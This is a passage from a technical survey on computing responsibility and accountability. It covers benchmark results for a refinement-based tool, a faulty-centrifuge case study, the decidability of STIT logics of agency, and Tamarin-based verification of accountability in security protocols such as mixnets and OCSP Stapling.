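| philosophers | 36 | 22 | 22 | 0.73 s | 0.91 s |
| large frontier, reachability | 41 | 39 | 21 | over 60 s | over 60 s |
| large frontier, safety | 41 | 39 | 21 | over 60 s | over 60 s |
| almost empty frontier | 101 | 100 | 1 | over 60 s | over 60 s |
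| centrifuges | 1,715,201 | 53 groups | 2 groups | over 60 s | 23.1 s |
| clouds | 999,002 | 332,999 | 1 | over 60 s | 1.73 s |
| complex clouds | 999,999 | 857,136 | 4 | over 60 s | 3.01 s |

The gain from refinement depends on how many candidates are not responsible. In "station", refinement rules out only three of 27 candidates, which reduces the number of sets by a factor of eight, and the tool ran about three times as fast. In "philosophers", every candidate is responsible, so refinement only added time. In "clouds", refinement rules out all but one of more than 300,000 candidates. Without it, the number of sets would have about 100,000 digits.

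The 60-second limit hides most of the gain on the larger models. The paper's first version, which used a 30-minute limit and partly different models, shows it more directly. On a railway model with 53 states, four of them responsible, the time fell from 129 seconds to about 8 milliseconds, a factor of more than 15,000. On a model of Dekker's algorithm, which keeps two processes from using a resource at the same time, it fell from 7.2 seconds to about 6 milliseconds, even though 11 of the 23 states were responsible. Lehmann (2025) published the code behind these results as *Tool to compute responsibility using refinement*.

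The three frontier models are stress tests in which many frontier states are not responsible. Each wrong choice creates another block and can double the number of unions that the algorithm has to check. Starting with five random blocks instead of one solved "almost empty frontier" in 13 milliseconds, but it slowed "generals" from 0.96 to 4.9 seconds. For the other two stress tests, the tool chose the frontier state by counting transitions. One rule prioritized states with many moves to the region where C already wins, and another prioritized states with many moves to the region where even C and B together lose. Each rule solved one of the two models in under 0.3 seconds and timed out on the other, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which rule solved which model.

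Four rules for deciding which block to split next performed similarly in a comparison, probably because any block that can make a difference has to be split eventually.

Choosing a random state from Δ instead of the frontier timed out on all nine models, which the researchers take as evidence for the frontier heuristic. The timeout on "philosophers" is hard to explain this way, because every candidate there is responsible, so no split is wasted, and random choice took only 0.8 seconds on that model in the first version. Some of the timeouts may therefore have another cause, such as a change in the implementation. "Clouds" is stronger evidence, because random choice timed out on it in both versions and has only a tiny chance of picking the one critical state.

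### Estimating shares by sampling

Refinement does not help when hundreds of states are responsible. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues propose a randomised algorithm that approximates the shares in larger models, and the tool for actors can also sample coalitions. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* gives no figures for the error of its sampling procedure.

An algorithm can estimate each agent's share by drawing random orders of the agents and computing the fraction in which that agent makes the difference. With m orders, the standard error is at most 1/(2√m), so 10,000 orders give an estimate that is usually within 0.01 of the true share. This bound does not depend on the number of agents. Because adding agents never makes a coalition weaker, the algorithm can use binary search to find the decisive agent in each order, which means solving about ten games for 1,000 agents.

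Sampling cannot show that a share is exactly 0. An agent with a share of 1/10,000 has a 37% chance of never making the difference in 10,000 random orders. Small shares are common when there are many agents. If 1,000 agents have equal shares, each share is 0.001, and an error of 0.01 is ten times as large.

### A faulty centrifuge

The largest model in the table describes a medical laboratory in which ten centrifuges test samples for infection. A sample soaks along a test strip for three minutes, at 2 or 3 cm per minute if infected and 0 or 1 cm per minute if clean. A centrifuge reports an infection if the sample has travelled at least 4 cm. The specification requires the laboratory to process all samples and report the correct numbers of clean and infected ones.

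A model checker found that the laboratory could report too many clean samples. The program is hundreds of lines long, and the model has far too many states to examine one by one. Grouping by module and shared action left 53 groups, which was still too many for a direct computation. With refinement, the tool took less than 30 seconds to assign responsibility of 1/2 each to Centrifuge 5 and the scheduler, and 0 to the other 51 groups.

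The researchers then read the code for Centrifuge 5 and found the error. The code used "≤" instead of "=" to test whether three minutes had passed, so the centrifuge could stop early. If it stops after one minute, an infected sample has travelled at most 3 cm, and the centrifuge reports it as clean. The scheduler contained no error, but it had a share of the responsibility because it could have avoided the wrong result by never giving Centrifuge 5 a sample.

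The tool therefore found the right module, but a person still had to find the faulty line and recognise that the scheduler was working correctly. An extension for the visualisation program PMC-Vis helps by highlighting the responsible modules in the code and showing their shares of responsibility.

The engineers may not have needed responsibility values to find this fault. The model checker's counterexample would already contain a step where Centrifuge 5 reports an infected sample as clean. Centrifuge 5 also stands out in the code because it is written out separately, while Centrifuge 4 is a renamed copy of Centrifuge 1. The paper does not compare the tool with either of these simpler approaches. Its experiments measure how quickly a computer can calculate the responsibility values, and it reports no user study of whether engineers find faults faster with these values than with a counterexample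 alone. A fair test would give two groups of engineers the same faulty programs and counterexamples, show the responsibility values to only one group, and include faults that involve several modules.

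## Can a logic of agency (STIT) be decided by machine?

Every check so far started from a model of one particular system. A regulator who writes rules for all factories has no such model. One rule might be that whenever the fish die, some factory must have been able to save them. The regulator needs to check satisfiability instead, which means checking whether any system could satisfy all the rules together. This can also show whether one rule already follows from the others. It does exactly when no system satisfies the others and breaks it.

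STIT, short for "seeing to it that", is one of the most prominent logics for writing such rules. The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff began developing it in the 1980s. Whether an algorithm can decide if a STIT formula is satisfiable depends on the number of agents and on whether the formula mentions groups.

### Choices as rows and columns

The two factories, A and B, again have 20 kg each, and both act at once. In STIT, A picks a row of a table and B picks a column.

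| | B holds back | B dumps |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | alive | dead |
| A dumps | dead | dead |

Each cell contains one or more worlds, and each world is a complete way things could turn out. The formula [B]φ, "B sees to it that φ", is true at a world if φ is true at every world in the column B has chosen. If B dumps, the fish are dead at every world in B's column, so [B]dead is true whatever A does. The formula □φ means that φ is settled (true at every world in the table), and ◇φ means that φ is true at one or more of them.

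The operator [B] is the Chellas STIT, after the logician Brian Chellas. It has the odd effect that B sees to everything that nobody could change, such as today being Tuesday. Deliberative STIT excludes these cases by also requiring that φ was avoidable:

[B dstit: φ] = [B]φ ∧ ¬□φ

This is a one-step version of the active responsibility defined earlier for the robot and the plant. STIT can also express counterfactual responsibility:

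φ ∧ ◇[B]¬φ

This formula is true if φ is true and B had a choice that would have guaranteed that φ was false. The two formulas can have opposite truth values in the same case. If both factories dump 20 kg, neither is counterfactually responsible, but each deliberatively sees to it that the fish die. If both dump 10 kg, both are counterfactually responsible, but neither sees to it that the fish die, because the fish would have lived if the other factory had held back. A regulator who switches definitions therefore moves the responsibility void from one case to the other.

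STIT also assumes that agents are independent, so every combination of their choices is possible and every row meets every column. No agent can therefore control what another does at the same moment. Suppose A sees to it that B sees to it that φ. Then φ is true throughout every column that A's row meets, which is all of them, so φ is true everywhere and was settled anyway. In deliberative STIT, then, A cannot see to it that B sees to something. A manager can be actively responsible for an employee's action only through an earlier act, such as giving an order, and a single table cannot represent that.

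### From one agent to two

*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) determines the complexity of satisfiability for formulas that mention only individual agents. With one agent, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for S5, the standard logic with only necessity (□) and possibility (◇). Every satisfiable formula with one agent has a model whose number of worlds is at most quadratic in the formula's length, so an algorithm can guess such a model and check it in polynomial time.

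With two or more agents, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. The upper bound comes from filtration, which takes any model of a formula φ, however large, and merges all worlds where the same parts of φ are true. A formula of length n has at most n parts, so at most 2ⁿ worlds remain, and φ is still true at one of them. An algorithm can therefore guess a model of at most exponential size and check it.

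Some formulas really do need exponentially large models. Suppose n variables give each of A's rows a number in binary, and n other variables do the same for B's columns. A short formula can impose two requirements:

- Every row contains a world whose column has the same number as the row.
- Every column contains a world whose row has the next number, with 0 following the largest.

If there is a row 5, there must be a column 5, so there must be a row 6, and so on. The table therefore needs all 2ⁿ rows, which is more than a billion for n = 30.

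The proof that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard uses the product logic S5×S5, whose worlds are pairs (x, y). One of its operators keeps x fixed and ranges over every y, and the other keeps y fixed and ranges over every x. These are the operators [A] and [B] on a table, and Balbiani and colleagues show that STIT with two agents is the same logic as S5×S5. Maarten Marx had already proved that satisfiability for S5×S5 is NEXPTIME-hard. Adding agents does not make the problem easier, because a model can give each extra agent a single choice.

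The results are the same for deliberative STIT, but proving this takes an extra step. φ appears twice in its definition, so replacing ten nested operators one by one could produce 2¹⁰ copies of the innermost formula. Balbiani and colleagues avoid this by naming each part of the formula with a new variable.

### Why groups change the answer

When both factories dump 10 kg, neither alone sees to it that the fish die, but together they do. To express this, group STIT has an operator [J] for every group J. The formula [J]φ is true if φ is true at every world compatible with the choices of J's members. With two factories, the choices of the group {A, B} fix both the row and the column, so [{A, B}]φ depends on only one cell.

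With a third factory C, the table becomes a cube. [A] fixes one coordinate and ranges over a slice of the cube, while [{A, B}] fixes two and ranges over a line along which only C's choice varies.

The product logic S5³ has three operators, each varying one coordinate and fixing the other two. With two agents, fixing A's choice is the same as varying only B's, so individual operators are enough to express the corresponding product logic. With three agents, varying only C's choice means fixing both A's and B's, which requires the group operator [{A, B}].

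Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, use this correspondence to prove that group STIT is undecidable. They translate any formula of S5³ into group STIT:

1. They replace each operator that varies one agent's coordinate with the operator for the group of all other agents.
2. They add a clause saying that the joint choice of all agents settles every variable in the formula. This is necessary because a cell can contain several worlds in STIT but only one in S5³.

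The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is. An algorithm for group STIT would therefore also decide S5³, which earlier work had proved undecidable. Each operator of a product logic can be read as a quantifier over one variable, and first-order logic is decidable with only two variables but undecidable with three.

Group STIT with three or more agents also has no finite list of axioms from which the usual rules derive all its valid formulas. Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber add in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) that this logic lacks the finite model property, meaning that some formulas are satisfiable only in infinite models. Filtration therefore cannot work for the whole language.

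### Exactly how many agents?

A 2008 theorem establishes that group STIT is undecidable for three or more agents. Grossi and colleagues cite this theorem but describe the logic as undecidable for "more than 3 agents", which would leave the case of three agents open.

With two agents, the only groups are the empty group, {A}, {B} and {A, B}, and satisfiability is decidable. Herzig and Schwarzentruber did not prove this, but their conjecture about fragments of group STIT implies that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete. An extension of the filtration argument confirms this.

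The difficulty is that after merging, one cell may contain two worlds u and v that the joint choice of A and B used to separate. To separate them again, copy the row and the column of that cell and fill the four resulting cells like this:

| | Column, copy 1 | Column, copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row, copy 1 | u | v |
| Row, copy 2 | v | u |

Each copy of the row still contains both u and v, and so does each copy of the column, so the truth values of [A] and [B] formulas do not change. But each joint choice now leads to only one of the two worlds. With enough copies, the same method repairs all cells at once. The original merged model has at most exponentially many worlds, so the problem is in NEXPTIME. It is also NEXPTIME-hard because it includes STIT for two individual agents.

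The method also works for more agents if formulas mention only individual agents and the group of all agents. With three agents, it stops working when formulas can also mention pairs.

### Fragments that remain decidable

Undecidability applies to the whole language of group STIT, but many statements about responsibility need only part of it. The formula for counterfactual responsibility always uses ◇ and [J] together, as in "J had a choice that would have guaranteed ¬φ". Coalition Logic combines these two operators with "in the next state" into a single operator, and its satisfiability problem is PSPACE-complete. Herzig and Schwarzentruber report that the complexity stays the same if "next" is a separate operator. In this fragment, a regulator can write that the fish die in the next state, that J could have guaranteed otherwise and that no smaller group could have. Under the counterfactual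 definition, requiring the responsible group to be minimal therefore does not cause undecidability, whatever the group's size.

Statements about what groups actually do are more likely to lead to undecidability. For example, "A, B and C together saw to it that the fish died, but no two of them did" uses the operators for all three pairs. This statement does not cause undecidability on its own, because no STIT operator occurs inside another. The undecidability proof requires formulas that nest the pair operators to unlimited depth, as in "A and B see to it that A and C do not see to it that …".

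Restricting which groups a formula can mention also makes satisfiability easier to decide. For example, a ship's rules might mention only the captain, the captain with the first officer, and the whole crew. Each group contains the previous one, and Herzig and Schwarzentruber show that satisfiability is NP-complete for any fixed chain like this. If the chain can grow with the formula, the problem probably becomes harder, since Grossi and colleagues prove that the corresponding fragment of a closely related logic is PSPACE-complete.

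Herzig and Schwarzentruber conjecture that undecidability begins once the language includes three groups that, together with their pairwise overlaps, make six different sets. For example, the groups {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} overlap in {A}, {B} and {C}. Emiliano Lorini and François Schwarzentruber identified further decidable fragments in 2011, and Schwarzentruber published more complexity results for STIT fragments in 2012.

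### Limiting the number of choices

Grossi and colleagues keep all the groups but limit how many choices each agent has. If each factory has at most four choices, two binary digits can number them. "A and B see to it that φ" then means that φ is true at every world where the digits of A and B have their current values. Another formula expresses independence by requiring every combination of digits to occur.

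Group STIT with a limited number of choices can be translated into the logic PECP, whose operators express that φ is true wherever certain variables keep their present values. Satisfiability for PECP is in NEXPTIME, so this version of group STIT is decidable. If the number of agents is also fixed, the sets of digits that encode the agents' choices have a fixed size, and satisfiability is NP-complete.

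Limiting each agent's choices to a fixed number is reasonable for machines with a fixed set of commands. Any formula that is satisfiable under such a limit has a finite model, so a formula that is satisfiable only in infinite models requires some agent to have infinitely many choices. However, if the algorithm finds no model with four choices per agent, there may still be one with five.

### Proofs and counter-models

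Guessing a model of exponential size can prove an upper bound, but it is not a practical method. It also does not show a regulator why a set of rules is inconsistent. Proof search can show this by starting from the assumption that a formula is false and deriving the consequences step by step, until it reaches a contradiction or a complete counter-model.

Lyon and van Berkel (2019), in *Automating Agential Reasoning*, present such an algorithm for a single agent. For example, is the formula [A]p → □p valid, meaning true in every model? The algorithm proceeds as follows:

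1. It assumes that the formula is false at a world w. Then [A]p is true at w, and □p is false.
2. Since □p is false, it adds a world v where p is false.
3. It places v under a different choice of A, because p is true throughout the choice that contains w.
4. No rule applies any more, so it stops and returns a counter-model in which A has two choices and only one of them guarantees p.

The logic can also limit how many choices A has. If A has only one, w and v must belong to the same choice, so p is both true and false at v. The search then ends in a contradiction, and its steps form a proof that the formula is valid.

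With several agents, independence can keep the search going forever. For any worlds w and v, some world must lie in both A's choice at w and B's choice at v. When the search adds that world, it has to combine it with all the earlier ones, which can require still more worlds. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, add a loop check that makes the search stop for any number of individual agents. They argue that an earlier method by Negri and Pavlović can fail to stop because it lacks such a check. The worst case remains exponential, since the problem is NEXPTIME-hard.

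The 2024 calculus also has an operator for "agent i ought to see to it that φ", following the philosopher John Horty. An algorithm can use it for three tasks:

- Duty checking: does an obligation follow from the given facts and rules?
- Compliance checking: is a choice that the agent is considering compatible with them?
- Joint fulfilment checking: can the agent still meet all of its obligations together?

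In each case, the output is a proof or a counter-model that a person can inspect.

### Adding time and obligations

A single table represents one moment, so it cannot describe a rule with a deadline or a factory that moves second. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) combines STIT with obligations and the temporal operators "next" and "until". Its models, called interpreted systems, consist of a set of histories, each an endless sequence of stages. Two histories share a table at a given stage if they have been identical up to then. After the agents choose, two histories can still share a table only if each agent made the same choice in both.

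The logic can describe how choices create duties. Suppose b offers to sell a phone to a. Then a has a choice that guarantees that, at the next stage, a ought to pay and b ought to hand over the phone:

◇[a]X(O_a[a]pay ∧ O_b[b]deliver)

In this logic, every agent must have at least one permitted choice, and its obligations are whatever all its permitted choices have in common. An agent can therefore never have a duty that none of its choices would guarantee. A set of rules is unsatisfiable if it includes that factory A ought to see to it that the fish live, while B also holds 20 kg and acts at the same time. A satisfiability check would reveal this mistake before anyone blamed A for breaking the rule.

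Rong and Ding prove that their logic is decidable. This does not conflict with the undecidability of group STIT, because their logic's only group operator is the one for all agents together. They again use filtration, but they merge two worlds only if the worlds agree on the parts of the formula and the other worlds in their tables satisfy the same combinations of parts. There can be about 2ⁿ combinations, and thus about 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of them, so the merged model can be doubly exponential in size. Searching all models of that size can be done with a doubly exponential amount of memory, so the problem is in 2-EXPSPACE.

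Rong and Ding call this a "very rough upper bound" and expect the problem to be 2EXPTIME-complete. They base this expectation on Joseph Boudou and Emiliano Lorini's 2018 proof of 2EXPTIME-completeness for a temporal STIT logic without the operator for all agents together.

| Language | Agents | Satisfiability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals only | one | NP-complete | Balbiani and colleagues |
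| Individuals only | two or more | NEXPTIME-complete | Balbiani and colleagues |
| All groups | two | NEXPTIME-complete | filtration argument above |
| All groups | three or more | undecidable | Herzig and Schwarzentruber |
| A fixed chain of nested groups | any number | NP-complete | Herzig and Schwarzentruber |
| All groups, limited choices | any number | in NEXPTIME | Grossi and colleagues |
| Individuals and everyone together, with time and obligations | any number | in 2-EXPSPACE | Rong and Ding |

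### Checking one system instead of all systems

An auditor investigating one accident already has a model, so the problem is model checking rather than satisfiability. If the model is given as a finite table, model checking is easy even for group STIT. As in ATL model checking, an algorithm evaluates the innermost parts of the formula first. To evaluate [J]φ, it sorts the worlds into classes by the joint choice of J's members, then marks the worlds in each class where every world satisfies φ. The running time is roughly the length of the formula times the number of worlds times the number of agents.

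For example, this formula describes the responsibility void left by the two factories with 20 kg each:

dead ∧ ¬◇[A]¬dead ∧ ¬◇[B]¬dead

The algorithm finds no row or column where the fish live in every world, so the formula is true at all three worlds where they die.

As with a transition table, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of agents. Grossi and colleagues discuss a compact alternative in which each agent controls its own true-or-false variables, and every assignment of values to the variables is a world. Model checking group STIT with this representation is PSPACE-complete. If each agent has one variable, the operator for everyone except agent i means "for all values of agent i's variable". Nested operators can therefore express any sequence of "for all" and "there is", and deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

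Auditors may also want to check obligations in systems that change over time. Lyon and van Berkel cite an algorithm by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) that determines whether an obligation, expressed in a combination of deontic STIT and temporal logic, holds in a given model.

The regulator has the harder problem. If the rules concern individual factories, proof search always ends, though it may take exponential time or longer. If they make nested claims about what groups of three or more factories do, no algorithm can decide every case, but the regulator can still run two searches in parallel. The first looks for a proof that the rules are inconsistent and will find it if they are, because the conditions on STIT models can be written in first-order logic, which has a complete proof system. The second tries finite tables of increasing size and will find a model if a finite one exists. Both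 searches run forever only if the rules are consistent but every system that satisfies them gives some factory infinitely many choices.

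## How is accountability verified automatically in security protocols?

A security protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, for example to count votes. An auditor who checks a STIT formula on a model knows what every agent chose, but a participant in a protocol can break the rules in private. If an official sends a secret key to an accomplice, nobody else may see the message. A protocol provides accountability if, after every violation, the evidence it leaves is enough to name the parties whose deviation caused the violation. Designers want to prove this for all possible runs before anyone uses the protocol.

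### Deviations that nobody can see

No judge can meet the simplest demand, to name every party who deviated from the protocol, if some deviations leave no evidence. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) cites a 2009 result by Radha Jagadeesan and colleagues. In the 2009 model, the only auditor who never misses a dishonest party is one who blames everyone capable of dishonesty.

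Ralf Küsters, Tomasz Truderung and Andreas Vogt proposed a general definition of accountability in 2010. It requires that the judge never blame a party who followed the protocol (fairness) and that the judge blame the parties at fault when the protocol fails to reach its goal (completeness). A policy specifies what completeness requires. The judge need not name every deviation, because some misbehaviour is harmless or invisible. Künnemann and colleagues report an objection from earlier work that such policies are inadequate when parties collude, because the policy then either misses culprits, is unfair, or already contains the judging procedure it was meant to test.

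### Blaming causes instead of deviations

Künnemann and colleagues blame only the parties whose deviation caused the violation. A set S of parties is a cause if three conditions hold:

1. A violation occurred, and the parties in S deviated.
2. If all other deviating parties had behaved honestly, the same violation would still have occurred.
3. No smaller part of S meets the first two conditions.

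Suppose any two of three key holders can expose a secret. If A and B expose it together, the cause is {A, B}. If A and C also expose a second secret, there are two causes, {A, B} and {A, C}.

This definition identifies the parties whose deviations were enough to bring about the outcome, whereas most definitions in the earlier sections identify those who could have prevented it. For the two factories, let dumping be the deviation and the death of the fish the violation. If both dump 10 kg, the only cause is {A, B}. If both dump 20 kg, {A} and {B} are separate causes, whereas the counterfactual definition left a responsibility void. Every violation has at least one cause, as long as nothing goes wrong when everyone follows the protocol. Finding the cause from the evidence is difficult.

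To state this formally, let φ be the security property and corrupted(t) the set of parties that an adversary controls in run t. If t violates φ, the correct verdict contains every minimal set S for which there is a run t′ such that

r(t, t′), corrupted(t′) = S, and t′ violates φ.

If a run t satisfies the property φ, the correct verdict is empty. The relation r determines which alternative runs t′ are relevant. At a minimum, every party corrupted in t′ must also be corrupted in t.

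A verdict function assigns a verdict to each run, and it provides accountability for a property φ if every verdict is correct. The verdict {{A, B}} means that A and B jointly caused a violation of φ, while {{A}, {B}} means that either alone was enough to cause it.

### One protocol from property to verdict

In an example from Künnemann and colleagues, a hospital lets doctors open the files of other doctors' patients, because they may need to in an emergency. A trusted monitor M logs every request. With one doctor D, the protocol has two steps:

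1. D signs a request, but only if it is a normal one.
2. M checks the signature, logs the request and carries it out. M does not check whether the request is normal.

The security property φ is that M carries out only normal requests. The verdict is {{D}} if M carried out an exceptional request and logged it under D's signature, and empty otherwise.

Künnemann and colleagues translate the question of whether this verdict function is correct into input for Tamarin. Tamarin is a program that tries to prove claims about all runs of a protocol, with no limit on the number of sessions, or to find a counterexample. Its adversary controls the network and can corrupt a party, which reveals that party's secret keys. For the monitor, Tamarin has to prove these main claims:

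| Condition | Claim |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | There is a run where the adversary corrupts only D and M carries out an exceptional request. |
| Verifiability | The verdict is empty exactly when M has carried out only normal requests. |
| Minimality | M never carries out an exceptional request unless the adversary has corrupted D. |
| Uniqueness | Whenever the verdict names D, the adversary has corrupted D. |

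In addition, exactly one case of the verdict function must apply to each run, and the verdicts must be consistent with one another.

All the claims hold. Suppose the adversary corrupts D, takes D's signing key and signs a request for another doctor's file. M accepts the signature, logs the request and carries it out, so the verdict is {{D}}. Without the key, the adversary cannot forge a signature, and an honest D signs only normal requests.

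Different design errors would make different claims fail. If M did not check signatures, the adversary could submit an exceptional request in D's name without corrupting D, so minimality and uniqueness would fail. If M carried out some exceptional requests without logging them, the verdict would be empty after a violation, so verifiability would fail.

### Why claims about single runs are enough

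The definition of a correct verdict compares one run with others, but Tamarin proves claims about one run at a time. Künnemann and colleagues show how to replace the comparison with such claims. They start with the weakest relation between runs, which allows a run to be compared with any run t′ that corrupts no additional parties.

Suppose the verdict on run t contains the set S. By sufficiency, there is a run t′ violating φ in which the adversary corrupts exactly S. By uniqueness, the adversary also corrupted everyone in S in run t, so t′ is a permitted alternative. By minimality, no smaller set could have caused a violation. S therefore belongs in the correct verdict. Conversely, a correct verdict function must meet all the conditions, so a counterexample to any of them reveals a real flaw.

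The soundness proof must also show that the verdict leaves nobody out, but it does not establish this. Suppose the adversary corrupts two doctors, D₁ and D₂, but uses only D₁'s key to sign an exceptional request. The verdict from the log is {{D₁}}. But D₂ could also have caused a violation alone, so under the weakest relation the correct verdict is {{D₁}, {D₂}}. All the conditions still hold for the log's verdict, because the consistency condition applies only to parties already named in it. Most people would agree with the log's verdict, since D₂'s key was never used, so the better remedy is a stricter relation.

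### What could have happened instead

A second version of the hospital example also needs a stricter relation. In this version, a doctor can submit a request either alone or with the approval of the chief of medicine, C. An honest C never approves exceptional requests. Suppose D and C collude, and M carries out an exceptional request that C approved. The expected verdict is {{D, C}}, but under the weakest relation the correct verdict is {{D}}, because D could have submitted the request alone.

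Künnemann and colleagues avoid this by comparing only runs in which the trusted parties follow the same path through their programs. M uses a different part of its program for approved requests, so the comparison excludes a run where D acts alone, and the verdict is {{D, C}}.

Tamarin has to compare two runs, so the translation joins them end to end into one run and marks which half each event belongs to. Tamarin can then prove, for example, that M took the same path in both halves. The method assumes that each run follows only one marked path. For runs in which M handles many requests, Künnemann and colleagues prove a weaker result, which identifies who caused the first violation.

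### Any number of participants

These verdict functions list every possible verdict by name. If each of n parties might be to blame alone, there are 2ⁿ combinations. The list also cannot cover a protocol that anyone can join.

Morio and Künnemann (2021), in *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants (Full Version)*, replace the list with case tests. A case test describes one way of causing a violation and has a variable for each party to blame. In their example, a company database gives access to anyone with the signature of one manager or of two employees. The property φ is that nobody leaks data, and there are two tests:

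- Manager m signed for access and leaked data.
- Employees e₁ and e₂ signed for access together and leaked data.

The verdict contains every match. If Ana, a manager, leaks one file and two employees, Ben and Carl, leak another, the verdict is {{Ana}, {Ben, Carl}}. The same two tests work for any number of managers, employees and leaks.

Morio and Künnemann extended Tamarin so that users can write such tests and an accountability lemma, which states that a list of tests accounts for a property φ. From this lemma, Tamarin generates the following claims, which it calls lemmas too:

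| Condition | What Tamarin must prove | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | In some run, the test matches once, no other test matches, and the adversary corrupts only parties that the test names. | The test may leave out a party needed for the violation. |
| Verifiability, empty | If no test matches, φ holds. | A violation can go undetected. |
| Verifiability, nonempty | If the test matches, the run violates φ. | The test can raise a false alarm. |
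| Minimality | No match names only some of the parties that another match names. | The verdict can blame too many parties. |
| Uniqueness | The adversary has corrupted every party that the test names. | The verdict can blame an honest party. |
| Injectivity | Different variables stand for different parties. | The user should split the test into several. |
| Single match | In some run, the test matches once and no other test matches. | The test may never match, or may overlap with another. |

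The second condition applies to all the tests together and the other six to each test separately, so n tests produce 6n + 1 lemmas. The database example has two tests, so it needs 13 lemmas however many people work for the company. A protocol may still provide accountability if sufficiency, injectivity or single match fails, but not if any of the other conditions fails.

The definition also requires that, for every match in a run with many violations, there is another run that contains only that match. These lemmas do not cover this requirement, and Tamarin cannot prove it directly because it is a claim about pairs of runs. Sufficiency provides one example of each kind of violation, such as a run where only Ana leaks data. The replacement property then guarantees that the same run is possible with any other manager who could match the test in Ana's place.

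The replacement property holds if swapping names always turns one possible run into another. A user can establish this by checking that the protocol's rules contain no fixed names. A rule such as "accept any file that Ana has signed" could break it, because Ana could then do things other managers could not. Morio and Künnemann checked this requirement by hand in their case studies.

They also use a stricter relation between runs, under which an alternative run is relevant only if it contains at least one of the matches in the actual run and no new ones. This resolves the problem with the two doctors. D₂ matches no test in the actual run, so a run in which D₂ signs an exceptional request is irrelevant, and the verdict {{D₁}} is correct.

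Morio and Künnemann restate the general conditions in a form that works for any relation and prove that these conditions are sound and complete. They also report that one of the earlier conditions for comparing paths was incompatible with the definition of a correct verdict.

### Results on real and simplified protocols

In the table, the results down to Accountable Algorithms come from the paper by Künnemann and colleagues, and those for mixnets and MixVote come from the paper by Morio and Künnemann. A helping lemma is an intermediate claim that the user writes, which Tamarin proves first and then uses to finish the main proofs.

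| Protocol | Result | Lemmas | Helping lemmas | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhoDunit, without signatures | attack | 16 | 0 | 395 s |
| WhoDunit, with signatures | verified | 8 | 0 | 112 s |
| Certificate Transparency, extended | verified | 21 | 0 | 50 s |
| OCSP Stapling, trusted responder | verified | 7 | 3 | 945 s |
| OCSP Stapling, untrusted responder | attack | 7 | 3 | 12 s |
| Monitor with two request types, first design | attack | 17 | 0 | 5 s |
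| Monitor with two request types, corrected | verified | 17 | 0 | 3 s |
| Accountable Algorithms, first repair | verified | 27 | 1 | 5,792 s |
| Accountable Algorithms, second repair | verified | 27 | 1 | 2,047 s |
| Mixnet, duplicate messages only | verified | 13 | not reported | 26 s |
| Mixnet, blame first server, 2 servers | verified | 7 | not reported | 124 s |
| Mixnet, blame first server, 5 servers | verified | 7 | not reported | 134,160 s |
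| Mixnet, blame every server, 2 servers | attack | 7 | not reported | 12 s |
| MixVote | verified | 14 | 0 | 6 s |

In a small example called WhoDunit, S sends a value to A and to a judge, and A forwards its copy to the judge. If the judge receives 5 from S and 7 from A, either S is at fault for sending different values or A is at fault for changing the value. The judge sees the same evidence in both cases, so it cannot always identify the culprit correctly. If S has to sign the value and A has to forward the signature, a mismatch proves that S sent two values.

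Certificate Transparency publicly logs the certificates that identify websites, so that website owners can spot any issued without permission. The combined check covers two authorities, one that issues certificates and one that runs the log. Either can cause a violation on its own, so the gap described above affects the 2018 result. Morio and Künnemann later verified a version with any number of each kind of authority under their stricter relation.

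OCSP Stapling lets a website attach a recent signed statement that its certificate has not been revoked. The security property is that the website's secret key had not leaked before the time on the statement. The check succeeds if the responder that signs these statements is honest and a website always revokes its certificate when its key leaks. If the responder may be dishonest, Tamarin finds a run in which the responder reports a revoked certificate as good. Morio and Künnemann modelled time differently, which removed the need for helper lemmas and made the check about a hundred times faster with an honest responder.

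A mixnet hides who sent which message, for example in electronic voting. Each sender encrypts a message in several layers. Each server in turn removes one layer from every message, shuffles the messages and posts them on a public board. Afterwards, a sender can check whether the expected version of their message appeared after each step. If it is missing, the sender can prove this by revealing the random numbers used for the encryption.

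Morio and Künnemann compared two audit rules. Under the first, the sender blames the first server whose output lacks the expected message and then stops. Under the second, the sender continues and blames every server whose output lacks it. Using Tamarin, they found that the second rule violates uniqueness. Suppose server 1 replaces the sender's message with another. Server 2 correctly processes what it receives, but the sender's message is missing from its output too, so the sender blames both servers although server 2 was honest. The first rule passed every check for mixnets with up to five servers.

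In Joshua Kroll's Accountable Algorithms protocol, a tax authority evaluates many people's tax returns using the same secret rules. It commits to the rules in advance and posts proofs in a public log so people can check that it followed the rules. Earlier work had found that a taxpayer could falsely accuse the authority. Künnemann and colleagues designed two repairs and proved that each provides accountability for both the authority and the taxpayer.

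Anyone, including a journalist, can run the judging procedure, but it needs outside information on whether the result was correct. The result may happen to be right even if the authority has corrupted the log, and then the verdict must be empty. If the authority stalls by posting an invalid proof, an honest taxpayer stops without filing a claim, so the run contains no violation.

MixVote covers disputes in which a voter claims to have cast a ballot and the voting authority denies it. With case tests, one 6-second check covers any number of authorities. The earlier method took 5 seconds for one authority, 58 for two and 2,721 for three, and ran out of memory with four.

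### Limits of the method

Protocol verification is undecidable in general, so Tamarin may run forever on some lemmas. Helping lemmas can make it stop, but finding them takes skill. Even when Tamarin stops, its running time can grow quickly. For the mixnet with the first audit rule, each additional server from the third to the fifth multiplied the time by about ten, and the check with five servers took 37 hours. The number of lemmas stayed at seven, so the time grew because each proof became harder.

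The models also treat encryption and signatures as unbreakable, so a proof doesn't cover attacks on weak keys or on the underlying mathematics. They can't express statements about probability either, so Künnemann and colleagues left out the part of Kroll's protocol that makes random choices, which the protocol would need for an accountable lottery.

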